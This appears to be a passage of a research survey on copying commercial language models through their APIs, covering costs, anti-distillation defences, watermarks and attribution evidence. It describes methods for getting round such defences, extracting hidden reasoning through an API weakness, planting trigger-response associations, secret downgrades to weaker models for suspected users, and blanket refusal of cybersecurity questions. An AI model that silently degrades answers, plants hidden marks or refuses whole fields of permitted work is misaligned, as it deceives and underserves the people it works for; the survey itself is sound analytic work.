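Coding agents change the cost calculation because they resend the whole history of the job with every step. Shen and colleagues estimate that an average trajectory takes 35 requests, over which the model writes 7,700 tokens and rereads about 749,000. At Claude 3.7 Sonnet's prices, each trajectory costs about 41 cents, given a 90% discount on text that the provider has recently processed. At that rate, 13 million requests would yield about 371,000 trajectories, 23 times as many as the largest set in the SERA table, for about $153,000, or about $900,000 without the discount.

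These totals don't cover the full cost of producing a model. They leave out the base model, which Shen and colleagues downloaded for free but a company at the frontier has to train itself. They also leave out training the student, which at SERA's rate of 5.6 cents per trajectory would cost about $21,000 for a model with 32 billion parameters, and more for a larger one. The copier also needs prompts, accounts, staff and computers to serve the finished model, and has to pay for failed experiments. The $1,469 in the SERA table covers one training run, while the paper reports on 78 experimental conditions.

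Imitating a teacher model can cost much less than reinforcement learning. The SkyRL-Agent project used reinforcement learning to bring Qwen 3-32B to 39.4% on SWE-bench Verified, at a computing cost of $9,202. Shen and colleagues calculate that imitation would bring the same model to the same score for $352. That figure includes the cost of running the teacher on rented processors, but not the cost of developing it.

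### From small students to commercial models

Most of the students in these experiments have between 3 and 32 billion parameters. In He and colleagues' study, the largest student, GLM-4.5-Air, had DeepSeek-V4-Flash as its teacher. It improved from 35.8% to 39.7% on a harder set of software faults, but the method relied on the teacher's token probabilities.

A leading commercial model might gain more or less from imitation than the students in these studies did. Plain imitation added little or did harm when the student was already competent, so a developer whose model is nearly as good as the teacher might gain little from it. But the larger student in SERA learned more from the same teachers, and Ma and colleagues suggest that stronger students learn more from reasoning traces, including spoiled ones. A strong model may also have specific weaknesses, and the Django result shows that a few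 thousand examples aimed at one area can improve a model considerably there.

Commercial developers also combine any copied text they use with other data and their own reinforcement learning, and they keep the proportions secret. Measuring what the copied text contributed would require training the same model again without it, and only the developer has the materials to do that.

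## Changing or withholding answers to spoil copying

A provider cannot see how an answer is used after sending it, but it can change the answer first. It can choose wording that makes the answer worse training data for a copy (the "student" model), remove the reasoning, or pass the request to a weaker model. Because the provider usually cannot tell copiers from customers, many customers get altered answers too. A defence is therefore useful only if it harms the student model much more than it harms customers, and published test results conflict on whether any defence does.

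### Choosing words that teach badly

A language model can usually continue a sentence in several reasonable ways. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that shifts the teacher model towards the plausible words that would most harm the training of a student model.

The provider does not know which model the copier will train, so it uses a small open model with parameters θ_P as a stand-in. To measure the skill the provider wants to protect, Savani and colleagues use a loss, ℓ(θ_P), which is lower when the stand-in gives higher probability to a fixed set of good solutions.

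Suppose the teacher has already produced the text x₁:ₜ and might continue with the token x. A student that trains on x for one small step of size η moves its parameters to

$$\theta_P^{+} = \theta_P + \eta\,\nabla \log p(x \mid x_{1:t};\, \theta_P)$$

Here p is the probability the stand-in gives to x, and the gradient ∇ is the direction of change in the parameters that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. The harm from x is the resulting rise in the loss:

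$$\Delta(x) = \ell(\theta_P^{+}) - \ell(\theta_P)$$

Computing this directly would take far too long. A vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens, and each would need its own training step and its own run through the set of solutions, for every token of every reply.

Calculus offers a shortcut. For a very small step, the harm divided by η equals the inner product of two gradients:

$$\langle \nabla \ell(\theta_P),\ \nabla \log p(x \mid x_{1:t};\, \theta_P) \rangle$$

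An inner product is the same in either order. So the provider does not have to work out how much worse the stand-in gets when it learns x. It can work out how much likelier x becomes when the stand-in gets worse, which is much cheaper. The provider computes the gradient of the loss, g, once. It then makes a copy of the stand-in and shifts the copy's parameters a small distance ε along g, which makes the copy slightly worse at the task. For each possible next token it compares the two models:

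$$\hat{\Delta}(x) = \frac{\log p(x \mid x_{1:t};\, \theta_P + \varepsilon g) - \log p(x \mid x_{1:t};\, \theta_P)}{\varepsilon}$$

A token scores high if the damaged copy gives it a higher probability than the original does. Training a student on such tokens pushes it towards the damaged copy. The comparison takes one pass through each of two small models and scores the whole vocabulary at once. (The paper's derivation uses a slightly different version, which compares two copies shifted in opposite directions.)

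The teacher then picks its next token with probability

$$P(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\log p(x \mid x_{1:t};\, \theta_T) + \lambda \hat{\Delta}(x)\right)$$

where θ_T stands for the teacher's own parameters, τ is the temperature (higher values make the text more varied), and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The provider sets the strength of the defence with λ, and at zero the teacher writes as usual. As an invented example, take τ = 1 and a teacher that favours "so" over "hmm" by five to three. If λΔ̂ is higher by 1 for "hmm", the odds on "hmm" grow by a factor of about 2.7, and it becomes the favourite by roughly eight to five. A nonsense word that is a billion times less likely than "so" would need an advantage of about 21 to draw level. At low strength, then, the text should stay sensible.

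In the main test, a teacher with 7 billion parameters scored 72% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. A student with 3 billion parameters, trained on the teacher's ordinary answers, scored up to 52%. When Savani and colleagues raised the teacher's temperature until its accuracy dropped by 4%, the student still scored about 52%. With antidistillation sampling, the student scored as low as 40% for the same loss of teacher accuracy. The stand-in was a Qwen model and the student a Llama, so the harm carried over from one model family to another. In another comparison, antidistillation sampling left the student worse than if it had never trained on the teacher's traces, while the teacher kept 70% accuracy. Raising the temperature harmed the student that much only after the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20%.

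Accuracy scores make the defended teacher's output seem better than it is. In one of the paper's sample traces, produced with the defence at a light setting, the teacher works normally through a sum about a girl saving for a wallet, then calls her "Stingy Betty" in its conclusion. At a stronger setting, where the teacher still scored 71%, a trace about a painter's sales opens by repeating the word "fiber" and claims that its main role is to provide XML requests, then solves the problem correctly. This trace can count as a success because the scoring procedure adds the opening of a final answer after the trace and lets the teacher complete it, but few customers would pay for such output. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that tests of such defences should also check whether the traces are fluent and usable.

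### Rewriting the reasoning

Ma and colleagues, writing in February 2026, leave the teacher's word choice alone and have a second model rewrite each trace before the customer sees it. They state the aim as two conditions on accuracy:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(S_{\text{clean}}) - \mathrm{Acc}(S_R) > \delta$$

$$\mathrm{Acc}(T) - \mathrm{Acc}(T_R) \le \epsilon$$

S_clean is a student trained on the original traces, and S_R is a student trained on the rewritten traces. T and T_R are the teacher before and after rewriting. S_R should perform worse than S_clean by more than a large margin δ, while T_R should perform worse than T by no more than a small margin ε. The rewriting must also keep the answer correct and the meaning intact, which rules out adding nonsense to the text.

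In the simplest version, Ma and colleagues tell the second model what the rewriting is for. In a better version, they search for an effective instruction. One model proposes several, and the researchers train stand-in student models on traces rewritten under each, then score each instruction by how much accuracy those students lose. They give the proposing model the earlier instructions and their scores, and it suggests new ones. They also tried using gradients to alter traces, as in data-poisoning research, but this worked less well and needed a lot of computation.

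With the best rewriting instruction, students' accuracy was below 20% on both school and competition maths, a drop of up to 61.3% compared with training on the original traces. The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on the school problems and 22% on the competition problems. Students did even worse when a copier tried to counter the rewriting by paraphrasing the traces or giving more weight to their informative steps. The same rewriting can also add a watermark.

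The teacher's improvement probably depends on the choice of models. The teacher had 7 billion parameters and the rewriter 120 billion, and Ma and colleagues attribute the gain to the rewriter correcting the teacher's mistakes. A company selling its best model has no stronger one to correct its answers. It would have to let a weaker model edit them or run an equally expensive model twice for each request, and the customer would wait for both the answer and the rewrite. The tests covered only plain imitation by students with at most 3 billion parameters.

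A copier who can recognise spoiled traces can throw them away. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) therefore accounts for the risk of detection by changing only a few influential passages in each trace, so that the rest stays coherent.

### Nine defences compared

Jiang compared three simpler kinds of interference under the same conditions. In the first, a paraphrasing model reworded the teacher's replies with increasing freedom. In the second, the teacher gave deliberately wrong answers to a random share of prompts. In the third, the provider withheld part of each reply. The last column of the table shows the harm to an ordinary customer, which Jiang measures as the share of the teacher's own score lost, averaged over the three tests.

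| Defence | Student: maths | Student: programming | Student: chat (1–10) | Loss to the teacher's own scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | – |
| Light paraphrase | 66.0% | 92.7% | 8.08 | 3.0% |
| Medium paraphrase | 63.4% | 90.9% | 8.24 | 3.4% |
| Free paraphrase | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 7.0% |
| 5% wrong answers | 66.6% | 91.5% | 7.84 | 1.7% |
| 15% wrong answers | 65.6% | 89.0% | 7.75 | 5.2% |
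| 30% wrong answers | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 9.8% |
| Working removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 31.1% |
| Replies cut at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 4.6% |
| Replies cut at 1,024 tokens | 67.4% | 89.0% | 8.11 | 1.4% |

Paraphrasing had no consistent effect on the student, which got its best maths and chat scores from the freest paraphrasing. It hurt customers who wanted code, because rewording a program can break it, and the teacher's programming score fell by 9 to 12%. Giving wrong answers also hurt customers more than copiers. At the 30% setting, the teacher lost almost a quarter of its maths score, while the student lost about one point.

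Jiang concludes that output-level defences are "generally insufficient to prevent knowledge distillation", because a copier and a customer value the same thing in an answer. The conclusion may be right, but this experiment is limited evidence for it. Jiang tested one teacher and one student from the same model family, and deliberately chose a student that was already capable. A maths or programming score that held steady under a defence may reflect skill the student had before seeing the teacher's answers. Wrong answers did lower the chat score steadily, but by a modest 7%, from 8.20 with no defence to 7.63 at the 30% setting.

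The figures for removing the working also look odd. Jiang reports that this cut the teacher's own maths score from 78.4% to 12.6%, and calls it a severe loss for customers. But in Jiang's procedure the teacher writes its full reply before the defence strips out the working, so a correct final answer should stay correct. The fall suggests that the stripping often lost or garbled the answer, or that the marking program could no longer read it. If the student trained on answers damaged in the same way, its drop to 31.4% exaggerates how much hiding the reasoning hinders copying. A commercial service that reasons privately and then answers does not lose accuracy in this way, though its customers lose the explanation.

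Jiang suggests that any rewording that preserves the meaning of a correct answer also preserves its value for training, but Ma and colleagues claim to have preserved the meaning and destroyed most of the value. Jiang's paraphraser was not instructed to harm student models, while Ma's rewriter followed an instruction selected because it harmed them. Ma's students were also smaller than Jiang's. Ma's rewritten traces may also have become less clear, to human readers as well as student models, in ways that an accuracy score would not detect.

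### How strong is the copier?

Except where Ma and colleagues tried two countermeasures, these tests assume a careless copier, who sends each prompt once and trains on whatever comes back. Libon and colleagues propose that every claim about a defence should specify the copier it was tested against, in three parts. The query budget, Q, is the number of requests the copier can send. The data budget, D, is the number of different prompts it has. The interface profile, P, lists what the API accepts and returns, including whether replies contain token probabilities and whether the provider summarises the reasoning. The specification sets no limit on what the copier does on its own computers, because the provider cannot restrict it.

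Libon and colleagues applied this to antidistillation sampling, using the original models and 5,231 school maths problems, at five settings that left the teacher at least 70% accurate. The original evaluation had set Q equal to D and trained the student on the collected text unaltered. At the stronger settings, the student ended up below its untrained level, which made the traces seem worthless. Libon and colleagues kept Q equal to D but tidied the text before training, and the student rose above its untrained level at all five settings.

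In the next test, the copier could send more requests and repeat prompts that had produced wrong answers. With twice as many requests as prompts, the student recovered nearly all its lost accuracy at the three weakest settings. To do this, the copier needs a way to tell which answers are wrong, which is easy for school maths but much harder for an essay or a legal opinion.

Finally, they changed the interface to let the copier supply the opening of the teacher's reply. DeepSeek offers this option to its API customers, and Anthropic withdrew it starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Supplying the opening added about five percentage points, and with larger query budgets the student recovered almost completely at all five settings. A provider could therefore deploy a defence that had passed its tests, then undo most of its protection by adding a feature like this for customers' convenience.

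Libon and colleagues allow the copier as many requests as an honest customer would need to get correct answers. If the defence causes the teacher to make more mistakes, the customer has to ask again, so the copier may too. A teacher that is right 70% of the time on every problem needs 1/0.7, or about 1.4, attempts per correct answer, which gives the copier roughly 7,500 requests for its 5,231 prompts. The average is higher in practice because real problems vary in difficulty. A stronger defence also gives the copier more requests, and at the stronger settings a copier who made no more requests than an honest customer recovered nearly everything.

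A serious copier would also keep training the student after imitation. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) tested the same defence on a student with half a billion parameters. At settings that lowered the teacher's score by 10% and 30%, students trained on spoiled traces at first did worse than one trained on clean traces. Reinforcement learning almost closed the gap, and these students then did better than a model trained with reinforcement learning alone. A setting that lowered the teacher's score by 86% did lasting damage to the student, but it would also make the teacher's answers too poor to sell.

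Javaheri and colleagues explain the recovery by what each kind of training changes. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If a student model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, a single attempt almost always fails, but at least one of 64 attempts succeeds about 73% of the time. In these experiments, imitation mainly increased the number of problems a student could solve in many attempts. Reinforcement learning needs only an occasional success, so spoiled traces may still prepare a student for it even if they leave the student unreliable. The experiments used small models and maths with checkable answers, and it is uncertain how well the result applies to large models or to tasks without a clear right answer.

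### Summaries and hidden reasoning

Commercial providers mostly withhold reasoning instead of altering it to spoil copying. APIs for Claude, GPT and Gemini models return a summary of the reasoning with the full final answer. Libon and colleagues mention that summaries also shorten delays, and Javaheri and colleagues cite a report that summaries stop models leaking memorised passwords and API keys.

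Some interference is less visible. In March 2026, leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, exposed two measures that Libon and colleagues class as defences against distillation. One summarises the reasoning between the agent's actions. The other silently adds descriptions of made-up tools to the instructions the model receives, presumably so that another model trained on the sessions would learn to use those tools.

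Summaries of a model's reasoning may protect it less than providers hope. Javaheri and colleagues gave a teacher's summaries and final answers to a weak model, which expanded them into full working, and then trained a student with 3 billion parameters on the result. The working only had to be useful for training, even if it differed from the teacher's own, and filling in a solution from hints is much easier than finding one. After imitation, this student scored lower than one trained on the teacher's full traces. After reinforcement learning, the two scored essentially the same on the harder maths tests, and both did clearly better than a student that skipped imitation.

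The result was similar with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as teachers. For that comparison, Javaheri and colleagues needed the hidden traces, which they obtained through a known weakness in the encrypted reasoning that some APIs return with an answer. Google had already fixed this weakness for Gemini. They disclosed their findings to all three companies before publishing. The weak model saw the final answers as well as the summaries, so the experiment does not isolate how much the summaries gave away. A provider that stopped returning summaries might still leak a good deal through its answers.

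A provider could shorten the final answers too, but then a mathematician who asks for a proof would get one with steps missing. Javaheri and colleagues doubt that providers could do this without losing customers to rivals that give fuller answers. They are more optimistic about refusing questions on whole subjects. Claude Fable 5 declines cybersecurity questions, and they cite a report by Anthropic that this defeated a rival's attempt to copy the model's skills in that field. Such refusals don't affect customers who never ask about the subject, but they shut out security professionals as well as the copier.

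### Weaker answers for suspects

If a provider has some idea who the copiers are, it can change only their answers. *RAPID*, a study of defences for image generators (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), reports that Anthropic runs a detector on requests to Claude Fable 5 and uses a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, to answer those the detector links to distillation. A provider can tell the customer about such a switch or keep it secret. The joint advisory that CISA, the NSA and the FBI issued in September 2026 recommends that American companies vary the answers they give to suspected copiers, or switch them to weaker models without telling them.

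Secrecy matters because a copier who gets a refusal opens another account, whereas one who notices nothing goes on paying for poor training data. The copier's obvious response is to test what it is buying. Jiang expects copiers to probe an API for signs of a defence and adapt to what they find. A copier who has reliable results from the full model can put the same questions to a suspect account and compare scores. Suppose the full model answers a share p₁ of the questions correctly and the substitute a share p₂. To tell them apart with a 5% risk of error in either direction takes about

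$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\left[\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)} + \sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}\right]}{p_1 - p_2}\right)^2$$

questions. With scores of 80% and 70%, that is about 200. With 80% and 78%, it is about 4,500, still a trivial number for a campaign of millions of requests. The provider can make the test less informative by switching only some requests, or only those that look like copying, so that the test questions reach the full model and the rest do not. The copier then has to keep checking the material it collects, which is slow and, for open-ended work, difficult.

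A substitute model similar enough to the original to go unnoticed may also be good enough to learn from. In Shen and colleagues' coding experiments, two teachers that differed by ten points produced students that differed by only half a point. Secretly switching to a weaker model should hurt a copier more when the copier's own model is already strong, because training on the substitute's answers may then not improve it. The switch would also hurt a copier who uses the teacher to grade answers, if the weaker model makes more grading mistakes.

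Some of the people who get the weaker model will be innocent, and when copiers are rare, innocent users can easily be the majority. Wang and colleagues point out that wrong flags significantly degrade the service for ordinary users, and a silent switch makes this worse because users who don't know about it can't appeal. A law firm whose contract reviews suddenly miss clauses would probably blame its own software or its instructions to the model. It could check for a switch with the same 200 questions as a copier, but it has less reason to think of doing so, and meanwhile it pays for a model it is not getting. A silent switch may also conflict with a provider's own promises, such as OpenAI's commitment to give notice of updates that materially weaken its service.

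Safety researchers are especially likely to be mistaken for copiers, because they send large batches of systematic prompts, often to find out how a model reasons. A researcher who unknowingly received answers from a weaker model could wrongly report that the full model lacks a dangerous ability or has a particular fault. The advisory recommends that providers tell safety researchers about the changes they make. To do this, a provider has to know which of its customers are safety researchers, and copiers have an incentive to claim that they are.

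## Finding a teacher's marks in a finished model

A provider that failed to stop a copier might still try to prove the copying by examining the copier's finished model. It can hide a mark in its answers and then test the suspect model for it, or it can look for unplanned resemblances. Planted marks are much better evidence, but the provider has to plant them before the copying happens.

### A secret list of favoured words

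*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced the text watermark that most later work builds on. Before the model writes each token, a program combines the preceding token or tokens with a secret key to produce a random-looking number, and uses it to split the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. It then adds a bonus, δ, to the score of every green token, and the model chooses its next token as usual. A bonus of 3 multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by e³, or about 20. Even a bonus that large rarely changes the choice when only one continuation makes sense, so the watermark appears mostly where several words would fit. The lists change with the preceding text, so no single word stands out to a reader.

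Anyone who has the key can recompute the lists and count the green tokens without running the model, as the same group explains in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023). If the green list covers a share γ of the vocabulary, about γT of the tokens in an unmarked text of length T should be green. The test score compares that expectation with the number actually found, G:

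$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)\,T}}$$

If the green list covers half the vocabulary, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green tokens, give or take seven. If a text of that length contains 130, z is 4.2, and the p-value, the chance that unmarked text would score at least that high, is about 1 in 100,000. A larger bonus makes the mark easier to find but makes the text worse, because it pushes the model towards words it would not otherwise have produced.

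### What the student inherits

A student that imitates marked answers also learns to favor green tokens. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez et al., 2024) showed that a provider can detect this preference even when the student's developer did not know about the mark. The trace is much weaker than in the teacher's text. If the student in the example above chooses green tokens 51% of the time, its z is only 0.02√T, and a tester needs about 45,000 tokens to reach the score that the teacher's text reached in 200.

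The preference also appears only after word sequences in the student's training data, because the green list for one sequence is unrelated to the list for another. Sander and colleagues therefore prompted the suspect with marked text similar to what it might have trained on. If the suspect's parameters were public, they could check which token it would predict at each point in a marked passage without generating text.

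In the main experiment, a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters wrote 100,000 questions and answers, some of them marked, and the researchers used them to train a student, an older Llama model of the same size. They then tried to detect the mark without knowing which answers the student had seen. With access to the student's parameters, they got p-values below one in 100,000 when 5% of the training text was marked. With access only through an API, they needed about 10% marked text and roughly 10,000 queries. If the provider had kept the exact answers it sold to the suspect, 1% was enough with either kind of access. The mark did not noticeably change the student's benchmark scores.

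A careless test can produce strong but false evidence of copying. The prompts in these tests contain marked text, so a model that repeats phrases from its prompt will also repeat green tokens. When Sander and colleagues counted those repetitions, the API test wrongly flagged models that had never trained on marked text, with an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰. The problem disappeared once they counted each word sequence only once and ignored sequences already in the prompt. An outsider who sees only the p-value can't tell whether the test included these corrections.

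The percentages refer to the text used for fine-tuning, which is a small part of a commercial model's training data. Thirteen million copied answers of 2,000 tokens each come to 26 billion tokens, or about a quarter of 1% of a hypothetical 10-trillion-token training set. That is well below the levels that Sander and colleagues could detect without knowing the data. A copier would more likely use the answers in a late, much smaller stage of training, where their share could be far higher. Further training can then weaken or remove the mark. In one of Sander's tests, a second round of training on human-written text weakened the evidence from a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁵ to about 10⁻⁸. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2023) also reports that student models lose a learned watermark when they are trained further on normal text.

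### How well the trace survives

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, tested what happens when the copier tries to remove the mark. They studied Kirchenbauer's watermark and SynthID-Text, which Google has built into its Gemini chatbots, by training two small Llama models on 200,000 watermarked answers from GLM-4-9B, a Chinese model. Ordinary paraphrasing of the answers weakened the inherited marks but left the strongest ones detectable. More targeted methods reduced every mark to the level of an unmarked model. Some of these made the students noticeably worse at conversation, but the best left their scores roughly the same as without any attempt at removal.

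Some marks never reached the student. If the green list depends on the previous two tokens, a student must learn a separate preference for every pair, and most pairs are rare. At that setting, Pan and colleagues could still find Kirchenbauer's mark in a million tokens of the student's text, but not SynthID-Text's. With three previous tokens, they could find neither mark. A provider can make the rule simpler so that students learn it, but a simple rule distorts the text in a more regular way and is easier for a copier to work out. Whether students inherit Gemini's mark therefore depends on settings that Google chose for recognising Gemini's own text.

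Copying from several providers at once also weakens each provider's mark, even if the copier doesn't try to remove it. In one test, half of the training answers carried Kirchenbauer's mark and half carried SynthID-Text. The p-value for the first mark rose from about 10⁻²⁸ to 10⁻⁹, and for the second from 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.003. As Pan and colleagues added more teachers with different keys but kept the total amount of text constant, the marks became harder to detect and the student's quality stayed about the same.

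### Marks made for students

Three methods from 2026 aim at the student from the start. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, keep the green list but change the bonus. They adapt antidistillation sampling so that its small stand-in model picks words that teach a student to prefer green tokens, instead of words that harm the student. For each possible token t, the bonus is proportional to

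$$\Delta_t = q_t\left(\mathbb{1}[t \in S] - L\right)$$

where q is the probability that the stand-in gives to the token, S is the green list, the bracketed indicator is 1 for green tokens and 0 for red ones, and L is the total probability of all the green tokens. Suppose L is 0.6. A green word with a probability of 0.5 gets 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and a red word with a probability of 0.3 gets 0.3 × (−0.6) = −0.18. A green word that the stand-in considers nearly impossible gets almost nothing, whereas the basic watermark would give it the full bonus. The formula comes from asking how training on a token would change the stand-in's preference for green words, with one simplification that Xu and colleagues prove only for a model whose last layer alone can learn.

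To test a suspect, they average its probability of choosing a green token over n different points in marked text. If that average is g, the p-value is at most

$$\exp\left(-2n(g-\gamma)^2\right)$$

With γ at 0.5 and g at 0.52, a thousand points give a p-value of 0.45, which is no evidence, while ten thousand points give 0.0003.

Ma and colleagues rewrite reasoning traces, which can spoil them as training material but can also mark them. To add the mark, they have a second model work a secret pairing of a trigger and a response into 10% of the traces. The provider later gives the trigger to the suspected model and checks for the response. A handful of answers is enough to detect the pairing, whereas detecting a shift in word choice takes thousands of tokens. When Ma and colleagues tested Kirchenbauer's watermark with the same limit of 5 or 20 questions, it failed completely on two of three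 student models. This is unsurprising, since Sander's group needed 10,000 queries to find that watermark.

*Asking Back* (Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2026) puts the mark in the teacher's conversational habits. Hidden instructions tell the teacher to end some replies with a question about the user's purpose or situation. In a subtler version, the teacher inserts advisory remarks that begin with phrases like "If you're aiming for". Students trained on the replies learn to do the same, and another model counts how often they do it. The researchers trained 63 students from three model families, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama as the teacher.

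| Mark | What the tester needs from the suspect | Detection | False alarms | Effect on the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu: fingerprint | Its next word, or word probabilities, at many points in marked text | 55% of marked students (basic watermark: 24%) | None in 100 unmarked students | 67% accuracy on school maths (basic watermark: 66%) |
| Ma: association | Answers to 5 questions | 55% to 100%, depending on the student | None in 100 trials per student | Accuracy rose from 88.8% to 91.0% |
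| Ma: association | Answers to 20 questions | 99% to 100% | 0% to 2% | As above |
| Yang: question in about 20% of replies | Answers to several hundred ordinary questions | Students asked back in 16% to 32% of replies | Unmarked students asked back in 0% to 1.7% | 20 users rated marked chats within 0.22 points of unmarked ones, on a five-point scale |

Xu's fingerprint detects copying about twice as often as the basic watermark for a similar loss of accuracy, but the loss is large. Ma and colleagues measured the same teacher's accuracy at about 89% without a mark, on closely related problems, so the mark would lower it by about 20 points. No company would do that to all its customers. Xu and colleagues expect providers to mark only the answers they send to suspected copiers. The student may then train on a mix of marked and unmarked answers, and the fingerprint got weaker as the marked share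 fell. The fingerprint test gave no false alarms in 100 trials, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, and the researchers chose the detection threshold using those same trials.

Ma's association has the best figures by a wide margin. It remained detectable after three attempts to remove it, all of which made the student worse at maths. But the copier in those tests did not know what the hidden pairing looked like, copied from only one teacher and did no reinforcement learning afterwards. As before, the teacher's higher accuracy probably comes from the larger rewriting model, and the method works only if customers can see reasoning traces. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (Cui, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related method for owners of text collections. They write passages about an entity that does not exist, so that a model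 trained on them can later answer questions about it. This would suit a provider less well, since paying customers would occasionally receive false information.

Yang's figures, unlike the other two, give the share of a student's replies that contain the habit. The paper does not report how often the test would wrongly identify a whole model as a copy. It compares the students with otherwise identical ones trained on unmarked answers, but a provider can't make that comparison for a rival's commercial model. Many chatbots already end their replies with a question, so a rate of 16% might be normal for a particular suspect. Yang and colleagues tested the method with reworded prompts, but not with a copier who edits the replies before training on them. The method's advantages are that it needs no access to the teacher's word probabilities and that users barely noticed the habit, though the study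 included only 20 people.

### Evidence nobody planted

If a model was trained before providers marked their answers, accusers have to rely on accidental traces. The best-known trace is a model giving the wrong name. When DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, users found that it often introduced itself as ChatGPT. This doesn't prove copying, because a model has no record of its own origin. It answers "Who are you?" by producing a likely continuation, and in its training data the most likely answer from an AI assistant may well have been "ChatGPT". A correct name doesn't rule out copying either, since developers usually train their models to give the right one.

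Writing style is harder to hide. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier that correctly identified which of five chatbots had written a text 97.1% of the time. The differences persisted after another model rewrote or translated the text. Copyleaks, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, used a similar approach to look for copying. In *Detecting Stylistic Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025), it trained three classifiers on text from four model families and accepted a verdict only if all three agreed. They attributed 74.2% of the text from DeepSeek's R1 to OpenAI.

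Sun's classifier could tell five chatbots apart almost perfectly, including DeepSeek, because its training data included DeepSeek's writing. Copyleaks' classifiers had no DeepSeek examples, so they could only match R1 to the nearest of four other model families or disagree. Their result shows that R1 writes more like OpenAI's models than like Claude, Gemini or Llama, but it doesn't show where R1 got its style. These classifiers may also miss real teachers. They found almost no match for Microsoft's Phi-4, although Microsoft's technical report names GPT-4 as a teacher of the Phi models.

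In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained student models on the outputs of known teachers, then tried to identify each student's teacher from its text. Shared phrases were unreliable, but recurring grammatical patterns, such as the order of nouns, verbs and adjectives, carried over. The method assumes that the real teacher is on a list of candidates. If it isn't, an investigator may accuse whichever candidate matches best. Yang and colleagues conclude that accidental traces like these can corroborate a planted watermark but can't replace one.

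Sander and colleagues note that a provider can also test a suspect model without a watermark, if it has kept the exact answers it sold to the suspect and the model's parameters are public. It checks whether the model assigns those answers unusually high probability. This gave very strong evidence in their test, but it stopped working when either condition failed. A copier who spreads requests over thousands of accounts makes the first condition hard to meet.

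### Other ways to get the same resemblance

The main rival explanation is that the marks came from AI-written text on the web. People post ChatGPT's answers on forums and blogs, and developers who collect web pages collect those answers too. In December 2023, xAI's chatbot Grok refused a request by citing OpenAI's policies. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, explained that the company had accidentally picked up ChatGPT's outputs while gathering web data.

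DeepSeek has given the same explanation. In supplementary material to the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, the company said that it trained V3's base model on ordinary web pages and e-books and had not deliberately added AI-generated text. It acknowledged that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have learned from them indirectly. This would account for both the wrong name and the similar style. But a company that had copied would also want people to believe this, and outsiders can't check it because DeepSeek has published its models' parameters but not their training data. The statement also covers only the base model, and a developer could add copied answers at later stages of training.

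Two models can also resemble each other because they learned from the same third model. If two companies train on a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, as the makers of Vicuna did in 2023, each company's model may look like a copy of the other's. A developer's suppliers can also do the copying. Sander and colleagues cite evidence that crowd workers, whom developers pay to write training examples, have used ChatGPT to do the work. A developer might also train on the answers of a freely available model without knowing that its makers had copied from Claude.

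How much a resemblance proves depends on how often it would occur without copying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of models that copied ChatGPT sometimes claim to be ChatGPT, and that 30% of models trained only on web text do too. Such a claim then doubles the odds that a model copied ChatGPT. Someone who started at even odds should now put the probability of copying at two in three, which may justify an investigation but hardly a sanction. Nobody has measured the real percentages, and the one for models trained only on web text presumably rises as more AI-written text reaches the web.

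Planted marks largely rule out coincidence, but some of the other explanations still apply. If a provider marks every answer, its customers will publish marked text, and other developers will collect it from the web. Gu and colleagues showed that a student can learn to generate text with its teacher's watermark, and they warn that someone could use this to fake the mark and damage the teacher's reputation. It also means that a third developer's model could inherit the mark from the student, even if that developer never sent the provider a request. A very low p-value therefore shows that marked text got into the suspect's training data, but not who put it there.

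### What would convince an outsider

A government official or judge usually has neither the provider's key nor the suspect's training data, so they have to trust whoever ran the test. A dishonest or overeager provider could try many keys until one seemed to match. If it tried a million random keys on a model that was not trained on its outputs, about one would give a p-value of one in a million or lower by chance. To rule this out, the provider could publish a cryptographic commitment to its key before the suspect's training began. The commitment is a string of characters that does not reveal the key but lets anyone confirm later that the key has not changed. The provider could commit to a planted association in the same way.

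A neutral examiner would then have to run the test on the suspect model and on others. If models from before the marking began also test positive, the method is flawed, as it was when Sander and colleagues counted repeated phrases. The examiner should also count every model the provider tried. At a threshold of 1%, a provider that tests 100 innocent models should expect to accuse one of them. The threshold therefore has to be much stricter, but in Xu's example of a typical improvement over the basic watermark, the p-value fell only from 0.09 to 0.01.

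The test is also more reliable when the examiner can download the suspected model. A company that offers its model only through an API could block the test questions or change the model between the accusation and the examination. It might also be passing requests on to the teacher, in which case a perfect match would be evidence of reselling, not distillation. Published parameters stay the same, and anyone with the key can repeat the test. Companies that release open-weight models, as DeepSeek does, are therefore easier to investigate in this respect than their closed competitors.

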